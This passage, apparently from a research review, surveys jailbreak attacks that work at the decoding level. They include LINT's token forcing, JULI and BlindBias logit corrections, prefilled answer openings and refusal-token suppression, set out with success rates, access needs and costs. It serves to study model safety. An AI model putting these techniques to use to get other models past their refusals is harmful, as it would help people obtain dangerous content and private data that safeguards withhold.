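| Vicuna-13B | 48 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 2.8 | 318 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 2.7 | 281 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 2.9 | 275 |
| Llama-2-70B | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 2.4 | 246 |

In total, LINT obtained an acceptable answer on the first attempt in 230 of 250 cases, or 92%. With up to five attempts, and without reusing sentences chosen in earlier attempts, it succeeded in 245 cases, or 98%. An answer counted as acceptable only if human readers, who were the paper's own authors, found it relevant, complete and clear.

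Before the human check, two automatic classifiers labelled LINT's answers toxic for every request and every model. LINT keeps only text that the target model has already classified as toxic, so this 100% rate means little and the human verdicts are more informative.

Each answer contained 1 to 11 forced choices, with an average of 2.76. Most were at the first token. Later ones were spread fairly evenly over the response, so LINT has to search for them and can't force tokens at fixed positions. After a forced choice, the models kept producing harmful text for 74 to 90 tokens on average, depending on the model.

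Forcing so few choices should also limit the damage to fluency that Yi and colleagues warn about, since the model picks all the other tokens as usual. To check the method, Zhang and colleagues ran LINT on 50 harmless questions and collected ten answers to each. All the answers were reasonable and none was toxic, so forcing low-ranked tokens does not make a model produce harmful text in response to harmless questions.

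Some requests needed more forcing than others. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training covers some subjects better than others. They also infer that the developers used similar safety data, because a few requests needed more forcing in all the models. The second inference is weak, since a request that is difficult to answer well would produce the same pattern.

### What the ranks measure

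For each answer, Zhang and colleagues noted the rank of the lowest-ranked token that LINT forced, and the last column of the table gives the average. They stress that these ranks are high for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's. Even 324th place is within about the top 1%.

But the figures can overstate how far down the list an attacker has to look, because LINT takes the candidate with the best entailment score rather than the first one that would work. If the 9th and 300th candidates both lead to usable answers and the 300th scores slightly higher, LINT records a rank of 300, although the 9th would have been enough.

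Pool size also affects the result. If LINT picked at random from 500 candidates, the lowest-ranked of two picks would rank about 333rd on average, and the lowest-ranked of three about 375th. The reported averages, 246 to 324, are only somewhat closer to the top.

For most of the runs, the ranks of forced tokens should probably be compared with a pool of 500 candidates, even though the paper gives the number as 1,000. In the results for individual requests, none of the 198 successful answers from Vicuna and the three Llama 2 models includes a forced token past rank 499, yet more than 20 have their lowest-ranked forced token between 450 and 499. This cutoff is hard to explain unless the search stopped at 500. Only Yi-34B has lower-ranked choices, down to 980. Wang and colleagues, who later ran LINT, also describe it as needing the top 500 tokens.

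The experiment therefore supports the claim that a pool of several hundred candidates nearly always contains one that can lead to a harmful answer. It does not establish how small the pool could be. Zhang and colleagues also tried LINT on commercial interfaces that showed only five candidates.

### Which parts of LINT matter

To find out what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues replaced or removed it and repeated the attack on Llama-2-70B:

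| Version | Success in one round | Success in five rounds | Mean forced choices | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LINT | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 2.40 | 229 s |
| Toxicity classifier picks the sentence | 34 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 3.33 | 510 s |
| Filter for negative words picks the sentence | 14 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 1.20 | 296 s |
| One forced token, at the start only | 26 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 1.04 | 40 s |

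With the toxicity classifier in place of entailment, LINT has 13 fewer successes in one round but only two fewer in five rounds. The paper attributes the smaller gap partly to the search for intervention points, which removes some of the classifier's bad choices. Entailment therefore mostly makes the attack faster and more reliable. An attacker with a worse scorer, more time and some way of checking the finished answers would get nearly the same results.

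The word filter does much worse, succeeding on only 30 requests even with five attempts. In its successful attacks, the lowest-ranked token it forced was about 8th on average, compared with 247th for full LINT. This is expected because the filter accepts almost any sentence without a listed word. Many of those sentences are refusals phrased differently, such as advice to read the book yourself.

Forcing only one token, at the start of the response, gives 26 successes, and further attempts add none. For roughly half the requests, the attack needed at least one more forced token to get a complete answer, because the model later turned back to refusal or harmless text.

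The same row can also worry a defender, since one forced token and 40 seconds were enough for the other half. The successful tokens ranked 13th on average. In the full version, only 12 of this model's 50 answers needed just one forced choice. A likely reason is that full LINT keeps forcing tokens until the model's own check detects no harmless ending left to cut, even where human readers would have accepted the shorter answer.

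These results cover one model and 50 requests, so differences of two or three successes mean little. The gaps between 47, 34, 26 and 14 are too large to be due to chance.

### Comparison with jailbreak prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared LINT with two well-known attacks that change the prompt. GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of tokens to the request and improves it step by step, using gradients computed from the model's weights. GPTFuzzer starts from jailbreak prompts written by people and keeps altering them until one works, for which it needs only the model's text output. All three attacks targeted Llama-2-70B:

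| Attack | Success in one round | Success in five rounds | Mean time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 25 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 1,093 s |
| GCG | 31 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 2,111 s |
| LINT | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 229 s |

The abstract's "92% versus 62%" compares LINT's average over five models with GCG's 31 of 50 on this one model. LINT's figure on this model is 94%, so the comparison slightly understates its lead. The lead is much smaller after five rounds, when both of the older attacks reach 92% and LINT reaches 100%.

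Zhang and colleagues also judged the prompt attacks more leniently by not requiring clear answers. They report that Llama-2-70B often stopped partway through its answers to GCG, and that role-play tended to obscure the content of its answers to GPTFuzzer. The paper illustrates this with one shortened answer per attack.

According to the abstract, LINT is also 10 to 20 times faster, but the table shows a smaller speedup for the standard version. By average time, it is 4.8 times faster than GPTFuzzer and 9.2 times faster than GCG. A variant that gives the model an agreeable opening phrase and considers only 50 candidates took 139 seconds, 7.9 times faster than GPTFuzzer and 15.2 times faster than GCG, and no two averages in the table differ by a factor of 20.

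The paper's comparison table gives 229 seconds for LINT with the opening phrase and 198 for the standard version. The ablation table gives 229 for the standard version, so the comparison table's labels are probably swapped. With 198 seconds instead of 229, the factors would be 5.5 and 10.6.

Wang and colleagues independently found a similar ratio on Llama-3-8B, where GCG took 937 seconds per request and LINT took 99.7, making LINT 9.4 times faster. It is therefore fair to describe the standard version of LINT as about five to ten times faster than GCG.

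LINT isn't the better choice for every attacker, because the three attacks require different access. GPTFuzzer works on any chatbot that returns text. For LINT, the attacker must be able to see the ranked alternatives and continue from one of them, and GCG requires the weights. Someone who has the weights could use all three. LINT also combines well with prompt attacks. With the agreeable opening phrase added, it succeeded on 47 or 48 of the 50 requests in one round, depending on how the labels should be assigned.

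### Code models and private data

Zhang and colleagues then tried LINT on models with a narrower purpose, including Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on programming. Code Llama-13B-Instruct, the conversational version, gave acceptable harmful answers to 28 of the 50 requests in one round and to 43 in five. The general-purpose Llama-2-13B gave them to 46 in one round and to all 50 in five, so the gap between the two models narrowed from 18 requests to 7.

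The Python version of the same model, which specializes in completing code, gave only one such answer in one round and two in five rounds. It scored low because it kept repeating itself, a known fault of language models that made its text useless, and not because it resisted the attack. Once Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition, LINT succeeded on 30 requests in one round and 37 in five rounds, though it needed 6.3 forced choices on average. Further training on code had evidently left much of the older knowledge in place. A low attack success rate may therefore come from bad writing, which a small technical change can fix.

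The privacy tests were much smaller and used three of the paper's authors as subjects. In one, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B their names and locations and asked for their email addresses. Under interrogation, the model produced all three addresses correctly. In the other, they supplied personal details such as names and birth dates and asked for likely weak passwords, and the model produced a real password for one of the three. Without LINT, it refused both kinds of request.

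Three people are too few to estimate a rate, and the paper doesn't report how many guesses at a password the model made. It also doesn't establish whether the model reproduced the information from its training data or guessed it. The addresses may well have come from the training data, since researchers usually print theirs on published papers. A password that follows from a name and a birth date could be a guess that any patient attacker might make. The two tests show that LINT can get a model past its refusal to discuss private details, but they give little indication of how many people's details a model could reveal.

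In the preprint only, Zhang and colleagues report that different models often made similar suggestions in response to the same request. They noticed this while checking the answers and concluded that the models share a base of harmful knowledge. This agreement makes it less likely that the forced answers are pure invention, because independent inventions should differ more. But the three Llama 2 models have the same developer, and any two models may have been trained on the same mistaken sources. The preprint gives no count of the similarities.

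### Later runs on Llama 3 and Qwen

All of these models date from 2023, and developers have changed their safety training since. Wang and colleagues provide somewhat newer evidence, because they ran LINT as a point of comparison for JULI, their own attack. They used its released code with default settings on four models without special defences, and measured the answers in a different way. Instead of counting successes, they had a language model grade each answer on two scales. The Harmful Score runs from 1 (the model refuses) to 5 (it does everything the request asks). The Info Score runs from 0 to 5 and puts more weight on whether the answer is detailed and usable. These are the averages for AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests:

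| Model | Harmful Score, no attack | Harmful Score, LINT | Info Score, no attack | Info Score, LINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.04 | 3.70 | 0.04 | 2.22 |
| Llama-3-3B | 1.21 | 3.68 | 0.21 | 2.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.40 | 3.77 | 0.39 | 2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.04 | 4.21 | 2.14 | 3.13 |

LINT raised the scores of all four models considerably. The two Llama 3 models resisted it no better than the older Llama-2-7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B already gave fairly harmful answers when asked directly, so LINT had less room to raise its score.

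On a second set of requests, MaliciousInstruct, LINT's Harmful Scores for the Llama models were between 3.66 and 4.11. Wang and colleagues also selected the 26 AdvBench requests to which two other models had given the least harmful answers. On these, Llama-3-3B's Harmful Score fell to 2.69 and its Info Score to 1.12, while Llama-3-8B's scores fell less, to 3.50 and 1.84. LINT's results vary considerably with the requests, even within AdvBench.

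The Info Scores suggest a weaker attack than the 92% success rate in the original experiment. On that scale, a 2 describes an answer that acknowledges the request but stays general, and a 3 describes one that gives real but simple or incomplete help. But an average Info Score of 2.25 can't be converted into a success rate, because it could mean that 45% of the answers were perfect and the rest were refusals, or that nearly every answer was vague. The requests and the judges were also different. The discussion in Wang and colleagues' paper makes LINT look weaker than it was, because it compares LINT's 2.25 with other attacks' scores without making clear that this is the Info Score and not the Harmful Score of 3.77.

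Another reason to be cautious in comparing LINT with JULI on these figures is that researchers who test an older attack as a baseline have less incentive to tune it than its inventors had. The scores may therefore understate what LINT can do on Llama 3, but they are high enough to show that the original result was not limited to the models of 2023.

The four models have at most 8 billion parameters and don't write out reasoning before they answer. For larger and more recent models, the closest evidence comes from Struppek and colleagues, who supplied ready-made openings instead of searching the ranking and bypassed the refusals of nearly every open-weight model they tried. Unlike LINT, their method couldn't intervene again when a model returned to refusing partway through. These repeated interventions nearly doubled LINT's success on Llama-2-70B.

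## How much of the ranking an attacker needs

LINT's main experiments drew on hundreds of candidates at every intervention point, but commercial interfaces show far fewer. *Certain but not Probable* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 most probable tokens with their log probabilities in late 2025. Google's Gemini returned only five when Wang and colleagues attacked it with JULI, and many interfaces return only text. Researchers have found attacks that work at each of these levels, though they take more work as the list shrinks. All the efficient attacks need an interface that continues from a token the attacker has chosen.

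### Five candidates in order

Zhang and colleagues tried LINT on three commercial OpenAI models whose interface showed the top five tokens and could continue from a chosen one. For comparison, they also limited LINT to five candidates on Llama-2-70B. They counted only one round per request, because further rounds gave the same results with so few candidates.

| Model | Success | Mean forced choices | Mean queries | Success with an agreeable opening | Mean queries with the opening |
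|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 4 of 50 | 2.4 | not given | 33 of 50 | not given |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 38 of 50 | 4.5 | 36 | 38 of 50 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914 | 38 of 50 | 4.3 | 33 | 38 of 50 | 38 |
| text-davinci-003 | 23 of 50 | 14.0 | 104 | 46 of 50 | 22 |

The model in the third row is a September 2023 snapshot of the one in the second, so their matching results are closer to one result measured twice. The attack used only seven or eight queries per forced choice, while the full version of LINT has the model write up to 1,000 candidate sentences.

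On Llama-2-70B, however, the shorter list cut LINT's success from 47 requests to 4. A list of five can be enough to attack one model but not another. Suppose, for example, that two models both refuse a request, and both give token D, which begins an answer, a probability of 1.5%. The first model has eight common ways to begin a refusal, each more probable than D, so D ranks ninth and a top-5 list hides it. The second model nearly always refuses in one of two ways, so D ranks third and an attacker who sees only five candidates can still choose it.

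The list must also contain a usable token at every intervention point. If it does so 80% of the time at each point, an answer with three points succeeds 51% of the time.

The runs with an agreeable opening suggest that the first position was the main obstacle on Llama-2-70B. Supplying the opening raised successes from 4 to 33 with a list of the same length. With the same opening and 50 candidates, LINT succeeded on 47 requests, about as many as with 1,000 candidates. A long list therefore seems to matter mostly for finding an opening, which an attacker can often guess. The supplied opening made no difference on the GPT-3.5 models, presumably because their top five candidates already included a workable start.

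Text-davinci-003 probably did worse because the five candidates offered poor starting points. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that it was less capable and knew less about harmful subjects. But an agreeable phrase adds no knowledge, and with one the model gave acceptable answers to 46 requests in their tests, more than either GPT-3.5 version. Poor starting points would also explain why LINT needed 14 forced choices without the phrase and fewer than three with it.

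These results contradict the JULI paper's conclusion that LINT can't run on current commercial interfaces, although its scores drop a lot on some models. When Wang and colleagues limited LINT to five candidates on Llama-3-8B, its Harmful Score fell from 3.77 to 1.98 and its Info Score from 2.25 to 0.93.

A short list restricts someone monitoring a model even more than it restricts an attacker, who needs only one usable word. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses the logits of two sets of words to track whether a model leans towards refusal or compliance. A top-20 list contained only 2–3% of the refusal words and 1.5–2.6% of the compliance words, too few to compute the measure reliably.

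### Adding a learned correction to the log probabilities

LINT ignores the numbers in a soft-label list. JULI, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, depends on them. It replaces LINT's search with a small neural network that learns, from examples of harmful answers, how to adjust the target model's ranking. In simplified notation, the adjusted score of token i is

$$s_i = \log p_i + b_i$$

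where p_i is the probability that the target gives the token and b_i is the network's correction. The network computes the corrections from the log probabilities at that one position. It reads neither the request nor the answer so far, so it has to recognize a coming refusal from the ranking alone.

With the five tokens from the first section and invented corrections, the calculation looks like this:

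| Token | Log probability | Correction | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (refusal) | −0.19 | −4 | −4.19 |
| B (refusal) | −2.19 | −3 | −5.19 |
| C (either) | −3.19 | 0 | −3.19 |
| D (answer) | −4.19 | +2 | −2.19 |
| E (nonsense) | −6.19 | 0 | −6.19 |

D now has the highest score. JULI adds it to the answer, sends the text back and repeats the calculation for the next token. It therefore needs prefix continuation, and a 200-token answer takes 200 calls.

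If the interface shows only the top three tokens, JULI has no values for D and E and gives both a placeholder well below C's value. With a placeholder of −9, the same correction raises D only to −7, and C ranks first. Since C can begin either a refusal or an answer, the attack might still work, but its success is less certain.

Wang and colleagues tested JULI with top-5 lists on two commercial Gemini models and on Llama-3-8B, for which they simulated a restricted interface. They compared it with a plain agreeable opening and with FLIP, an attack that disguises the request by reversing its text. Each cell gives the Harmful Score, then the Info Score, on AdvBench:

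| Model | No attack | Agreeable opening | FLIP | JULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.02 / 0.06 | 1.91 / 1.21 | 2.52 / 1.38 | 4.19 / 3.19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.00 / 0.02 | 2.09 / 1.29 | 3.13 / 1.33 | 2.52 / 1.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.40 / 0.39 | 1.48 / 0.41 | 2.87 / 0.87 | 3.12 / 2.21 |

JULI's score of 4.19 out of 5 on Gemini-2.5-Pro is the paper's most striking result. JULI did much worse on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where FLIP got a higher Harmful Score, although JULI's answers contained more usable information. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger Pro model's greater knowledge, which JULI draws on. That is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it, and the corrections may have fitted Pro better than Flash.

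The experiment on Llama-3-8B separates the effect of list length from differences between models:

| What JULI can use | AdvBench, Harmful / Info | MaliciousInstruct, Harmful / Info |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4.57 / 3.44 | 4.55 / 3.13 |
| Log probabilities, full vocabulary | 4.09 / 3.05 | 3.73 / 2.83 |
| Log probabilities, top 50 | 3.64 / 2.67 | 3.37 / 2.79 |
| Log probabilities, top 10 | 3.02 / 2.09 | 2.06 / 1.23 |
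| Log probabilities, top 5 | 3.12 / 2.21 | 2.57 / 1.67 |

The paper calls the AdvBench values of 3.05 and 2.21 harmful scores in its text but Info Scores in its table. The text describes them as comparable, although the second is 28% lower than the first. On MaliciousInstruct the drop is 41%, and most of it occurs as the number of tokens falls from 50 to 10.

The top-5 runs scored slightly better than the top-10 runs on both sets. A longer list can't contain less information, so this must be noise or a quirk of training. In a separate check on the same model, the Info Score ranged from 2.30 to 2.82 when only the network's random starting point changed, so differences of a few tenths in these tables mean little.

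With five candidates each, JULI's Info Score on Llama-3-8B was still more than twice LINT's (2.21 against 0.93). The token probabilities JULI uses probably help, since they show how strongly the model favours a refusal. JULI can also, in principle, raise the probability of a token that the list omits, which LINT can't do. In the paper's two examples of the correction network answering harmful requests alone, the output was gibberish that opened with "Sure", so the network had apparently learned to supply an agreeable opening. It must have learned more than that, because such an opening alone barely raised Llama-3-8B's scores.

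The network learns a correction that is fairly specific to its target. A correction trained on Llama-3-3B reached an Info Score of only 1.00 on AdvBench when applied to Llama-3-8B, compared with 3.05 for one trained on Llama-3-8B. An attacker therefore has to collect log probabilities from each new target before the attack begins, which again takes one call per token.

Models that expose their top-ranked tokens vary in how easy they are to attack. In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also steered commercial models using only the top-k log probabilities from OpenAI's interface. They report success on 75.2% of AdvBench requests for GPT-3.5-turbo but only 18.7% for the newer GPT-4o. They counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so both figures may be too high.

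### Estimating a ranking from samples

A user who sees only text can still estimate token probabilities by sending the same text K times and counting the next tokens. A token with probability p turns up at least once with a chance of

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

For 50 draws, this gives:

| Token's probability | Chance of seeing it in 50 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | about 30 |
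| 0.01 | 39% | about 300 |
| 0.001 | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | about 30,000 |

In the five-token example, 50 draws would yield A about 41 times, B five or six times and C twice. D would appear in only 53% of batches of 50, and even C would be missing from about one in eight. If D appeared once, an attacker would estimate its probability at 2%, close to the true 1.5%, but if it never appeared, the attacker could not distinguish it from a token that the model almost never uses.

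Sampling is a poor way to find the kind of token LINT forces. On Llama-2-70B, the lowest-ranked forced token has an average rank of 246. A token at that rank has a probability of at most 1 in 246, so 50 draws would reveal it at most 18% of the time.

A few draws can still be enough for other purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates token probabilities from samples to test whether one model derives from another. Its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.71 with one draw per position, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. The test scores the tokens of an existing text and mainly has to separate likely tokens from unlikely ones, without ranking the unlikely ones.

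### BlindBias

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues presented BlindBias, which adapts JULI to interfaces that return only text. At a given point in the answer, it samples the next token repeatedly, estimates the hidden distribution from the counts and applies a learned correction as JULI does. It gives tokens that never come up a small, equal probability, because a count of zero would otherwise rule them out.

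To see how much the estimate loses, Wang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-32B on 100 AdvBench requests with the real log probabilities and with several reconstructions:

| Source of the probabilities | Harmful Score | Info Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real log probabilities | 4.06 | 3.08 |
| Samples, with equal shares for unseen tokens | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Samples, with general token frequencies for unseen tokens | 2.78 | 1.94 |
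| Samples, with simple smoothing of the counts | 1.50 | 1.26 |

Hiding the numbers thus lowered the attack's Harmful Score by about a quarter. The reconstruction in the third row predicted held-out samples better than the one in the second, but the attack did worse with it. A more accurate estimate of the ranking is evidently not always more useful for steering.

Filling the gaps with a small public model recovered most of the loss. With Qwen3-1.7B, a relative of the target, the scores rose to 3.90 and 2.83, close to those with the real log probabilities. Two unrelated small models gave Harmful Scores of 3.02 and 3.38. This result matters mainly for closed models that have a public relative, since Qwen3-32B is open-weight and nobody would need to reconstruct its ranking.

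Sampling 50 times at every position is expensive. BlindBias saves calls by running a separate classifier on the answer so far, which judges whether it has already turned harmful. If so, BlindBias accepts the target's own next token, and after a few such tokens it lets the target write a longer stretch in one call. It samples and corrects only where the answer still looks safe. On Gemini-3.5-Flash, this had the following effect:

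| Version | Calls per answer | Positions corrected | Harmful Score | Info Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction everywhere | 4,000 | 100% | 3.96 | 2.81 |
| Selective correction | 283 | 5.25% | 3.58 | 2.27 |

The number of calls fell by 93%, but the answers were somewhat weaker. Answers were limited to 80 tokens, and 50 samples for each token account for the 4,000 calls. The selective version corrects 5.25% of the 80 positions, or about four. BlindBias always corrects the first few tokens, so most of its corrections are at the start of the answer, where safety training has changed the ranking most.

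Wang and colleagues compared BlindBias with four attacks that rewrite the prompt, on four models and three sets of requests, with two scores for each combination. BlindBias had the highest average in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but mostly by a small margin. On GLM-5, Qwen3-32B and Kimi-K2.5, it never led the best competing attack by more than 0.35 points. On Gemini-3.5-Flash it led by 0.47 to 1.86 points, so the evidence for the method comes largely from that model. The tests excluded responses with hidden reasoning, so they don't show how well BlindBias would work on a model that reasons about a request first.

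The competing attacks needed less access than BlindBias because they work on any chatbot that returns text. BlindBias needs prefix continuation. Without it, BlindBias could estimate the ranking only for the first token.

An attacker with prefix continuation can also ignore the ranking and supply ready-made openings, as Struppek and colleagues did. They left it to later research to supply another opening each time the model starts refusing again. The BlindBias experiments include no such baseline, so they don't show how much the reconstructed ranking adds to a well-chosen opening.

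### Sampling without continuation

An attacker who can neither see the ranking nor continue from a chosen token can only ask again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured what this achieves. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1:

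| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing so many samples magnifies any mistakes by the automatic judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as failures even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate on that model's answers can hardly exceed one in 50,000, although it may err more often on the answers of other models.

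Far fewer samples can also get past a refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged requests at an ordinary temperature. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on which of three automatic judges scored the answers.

Repeated sampling is wasteful for the attacker, because every attempt starts from the beginning and someone has to pick the harmful answer out of the refusals. To estimate the risk from repeated sampling, developers can use a method from Angell and colleagues, who sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

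### Access, results and cost

The table below orders the main results by what the attacker can see. Human readers judged which attacks counted as successes, while language models assigned the scores. Wang and colleagues scored JULI with OpenAI models and BlindBias with Gemini-3.5-Flash, so small differences between the two attacks' scores mean nothing. Every attack except plain repeated sampling also requires making the model continue from a chosen token.

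| What the attacker sees | Attack and target | Result | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list, up to 1,000 candidates | LINT, Llama-2-70B | 47 of 50 | about 200 seconds |
| Log probabilities, full vocabulary | JULI, Llama-3-8B | Harmful 4.09, Info 3.05 | one call per token |
| Log probabilities, top 5 | JULI, Llama-3-8B | Harmful 3.12, Info 2.21 | one call per token |
| Log probabilities, top 5 | JULI, Gemini-2.5-Pro | Harmful 4.19, Info 3.19 | one call per token |
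| Log probabilities, top 5 | JULI, Gemini-2.5-Flash | Harmful 2.52, Info 1.74 | one call per token |
| Ranked list, top 5 | LINT, Llama-2-70B | 4 of 50 | not given |
| Ranked list, top 5 | LINT, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 38 of 50 | 36 queries |
| Ranked list, top 5 | LINT, text-davinci-003 | 23 of 50 | 104 queries |
| Text, with prefix continuation | BlindBias, Gemini-3.5-Flash | Harmful 3.58, Info 2.27 | 283 calls for up to 80 tokens |
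| Text, without prefix continuation | Repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B | a harmful answer to 74% of requests | 10,000 full answers |

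## Other attacks that alter the choice of tokens

LINT, JULI and BlindBias use the target model's ranking, or an estimate of it, to decide which token comes next. In other attacks, which search less or not at all, the attacker writes the start of the answer, adjusts the scores of particular words, changes the sampling settings, or adds a correction computed from two other models. Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, and they were originally tested on models that developers have since replaced. The exception is writing the start of the answer, which has notable results from 2026.

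### Supplying the opening

The simplest method is to write the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. If x is the request and the attacker supplies k tokens, written ŷ, the model draws the next token from

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The attacker supplies the first k tokens, which in effect gives each of them a probability of 1, whatever probability the model would have given it. From position k + 1 on, the attacker changes nothing. The attacker needs either the model's weights or an interface that lets the model continue a supplied prefix, but doesn't need to see the token ranking.

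*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports a test by the research institute FAR.AI of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Kimi's technical blog describes as open-weight. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers supplied the start of its answer, using the same short text for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Because the text never changed, an attacker would need no skill to adapt it to a new request. Moonshot also can't stop people who run the model on their own hardware from supplying the start of its answers.

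FAR.AI had found much the same in May 2026 when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official interface. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request but complied with 99.6% once the researchers supplied the opening of its response. That attack also used the system message, where a developer normally puts standing instructions, and took about two and a half hours to prepare. A jailbreak prompt posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked every time and took 15 minutes. Since an easier attack also worked, the success of the supplied opening probably reflects weak safety training in general as much as a special weakness to openings.

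Results on closed models vary more. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, tried all 520 AdvBench requests on six commercial models that accepted prefixes. They used one fixed opening, then a version in which a second language model rewrote the opening after each failure. A language model judged the answers:

| Model | Fixed opening | Rewritten openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% |
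| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% |

Some of the improvement in the last column must come from the extra attempts rather than better wording. Claude's answers often broke off after a few words, which Li, Hu and colleagues take as a possible sign that a separate program stops harmful output. If so, the Claude figures measure the whole service and are weaker evidence of how the model ranks tokens. Any such protection was far from complete. Adding the rewritten openings to an attack that disguises the request raised that attack's success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 63.7% to 85.8%.

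Extra attempts also make it harder to interpret the larger study by Struppek and colleagues, which tried 23 types of opening in five versions each, or 115 attempts per request. As a control, the researchers sent each request 115 times with no opening. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests in the control, so the openings could have raised that figure by at most about 17 percentage points. They made much more difference on Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next, which refused most consistently in the control.

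In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning withstood general-purpose openings on 75% of requests. That resistance looks unreliable, because an opening that imitated the way the model usually starts its reasoning succeeded on 92.2%. This opening lowered the model's score on the mathematics test by only 4.8 percentage points, far less than openings that skipped the reasoning did.

However, an opening doesn't always bring out everything the model could write. Struppek and colleagues compared successful answers obtained with openings with answers from modified copies of the models, whose weights had been changed to remove refusal behaviour. A language model preferred the answers obtained with openings in 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, but preferred those from the modified copies in 85.8% and 92.2% for the two Qwen3-Next models.

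### Raising and barring particular tokens

Someone who controls decoding can also edit the logits directly. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, write the operation as

$$z'_i = z_i + \delta m_i$$

where m_i is 1 for the token the attacker wants and 0 for all others, and δ is a positive number. In the five-token example, adding 10 to the logit of D, the token that begins an answer, raises its probability from 1.5% to 99.7%. With a large enough δ this is simply a forced token.

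The attacker can instead lower scores. Setting the logits of the two refusal tokens, A and B, to minus infinity makes their probabilities zero, and the others grow in proportion. C then has 70.5%, D 25.9% and E 3.5%. The choice among these tokens still depends on the model's probabilities, and C may lead to a refusal.

ProMan (later called Enforced Decoding), an attack by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, forces the model to begin its answer agreeably. After that, whenever the model is about to write a word from a short list of negative words, the program forces a word of opposite meaning instead. Like LINT, it can therefore intervene late in an answer, but it reacts only to single words and misses a polite refusal that uses none of the words on the list.

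The experiment used the 520 AdvBench requests and four open-weight models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. When the opening of the answer was forced, a second language model judged between 69% and 91% of the answers harmful, depending on the target. When the prompt only asked for the same opening, the range was 24% to 87%. Forcing the opening made the most difference on a community-made variant of Llama 2, where the share of harmful answers rose from 24% to 69%, and the least on Vicuna, which rarely refused when simply asked. Shortening the forced opening to a single word cut the share to 33% on the Llama 2 variant, but lowered it by only about six percentage points on two other models.

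In *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues described an attack, originally called JailMine, that targets refusal words. They first sorted the refusals of five open-weight models by their opening tokens and found that 99% followed one of four patterns, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. If refusals begin in so few ways, blocking a modest set of tokens prevents most of them.

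The program raises the probability of an agreeable opening written for each request, then blocks refusal tokens for a short stretch. It samples several continuations for that stretch, and a trained model predicts how likely each is to lead to a harmful answer. The program tries them from most to least likely until one works. Like ProMan, it requires control over decoding that normally comes only with access to the weights.

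The attack succeeded on an average of 95.7% of requests in a subset of AdvBench, ranging from 90% on Gemma-7B to 98% on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Its lead over the prompt attack GCG came mostly from the two Llama 2 models, where GCG's success rates were 35% and 38%. The two attacks had equal success rates on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

### Output formats that restrict the choice

Many interfaces offer a legitimate feature that bars tokens. A developer whose program needs one of three labels, or data in a fixed layout, can supply a grammar, which is a formal description of the permitted output. At each position, software finds the tokens the grammar allows and sets the logits of all others to minus infinity.

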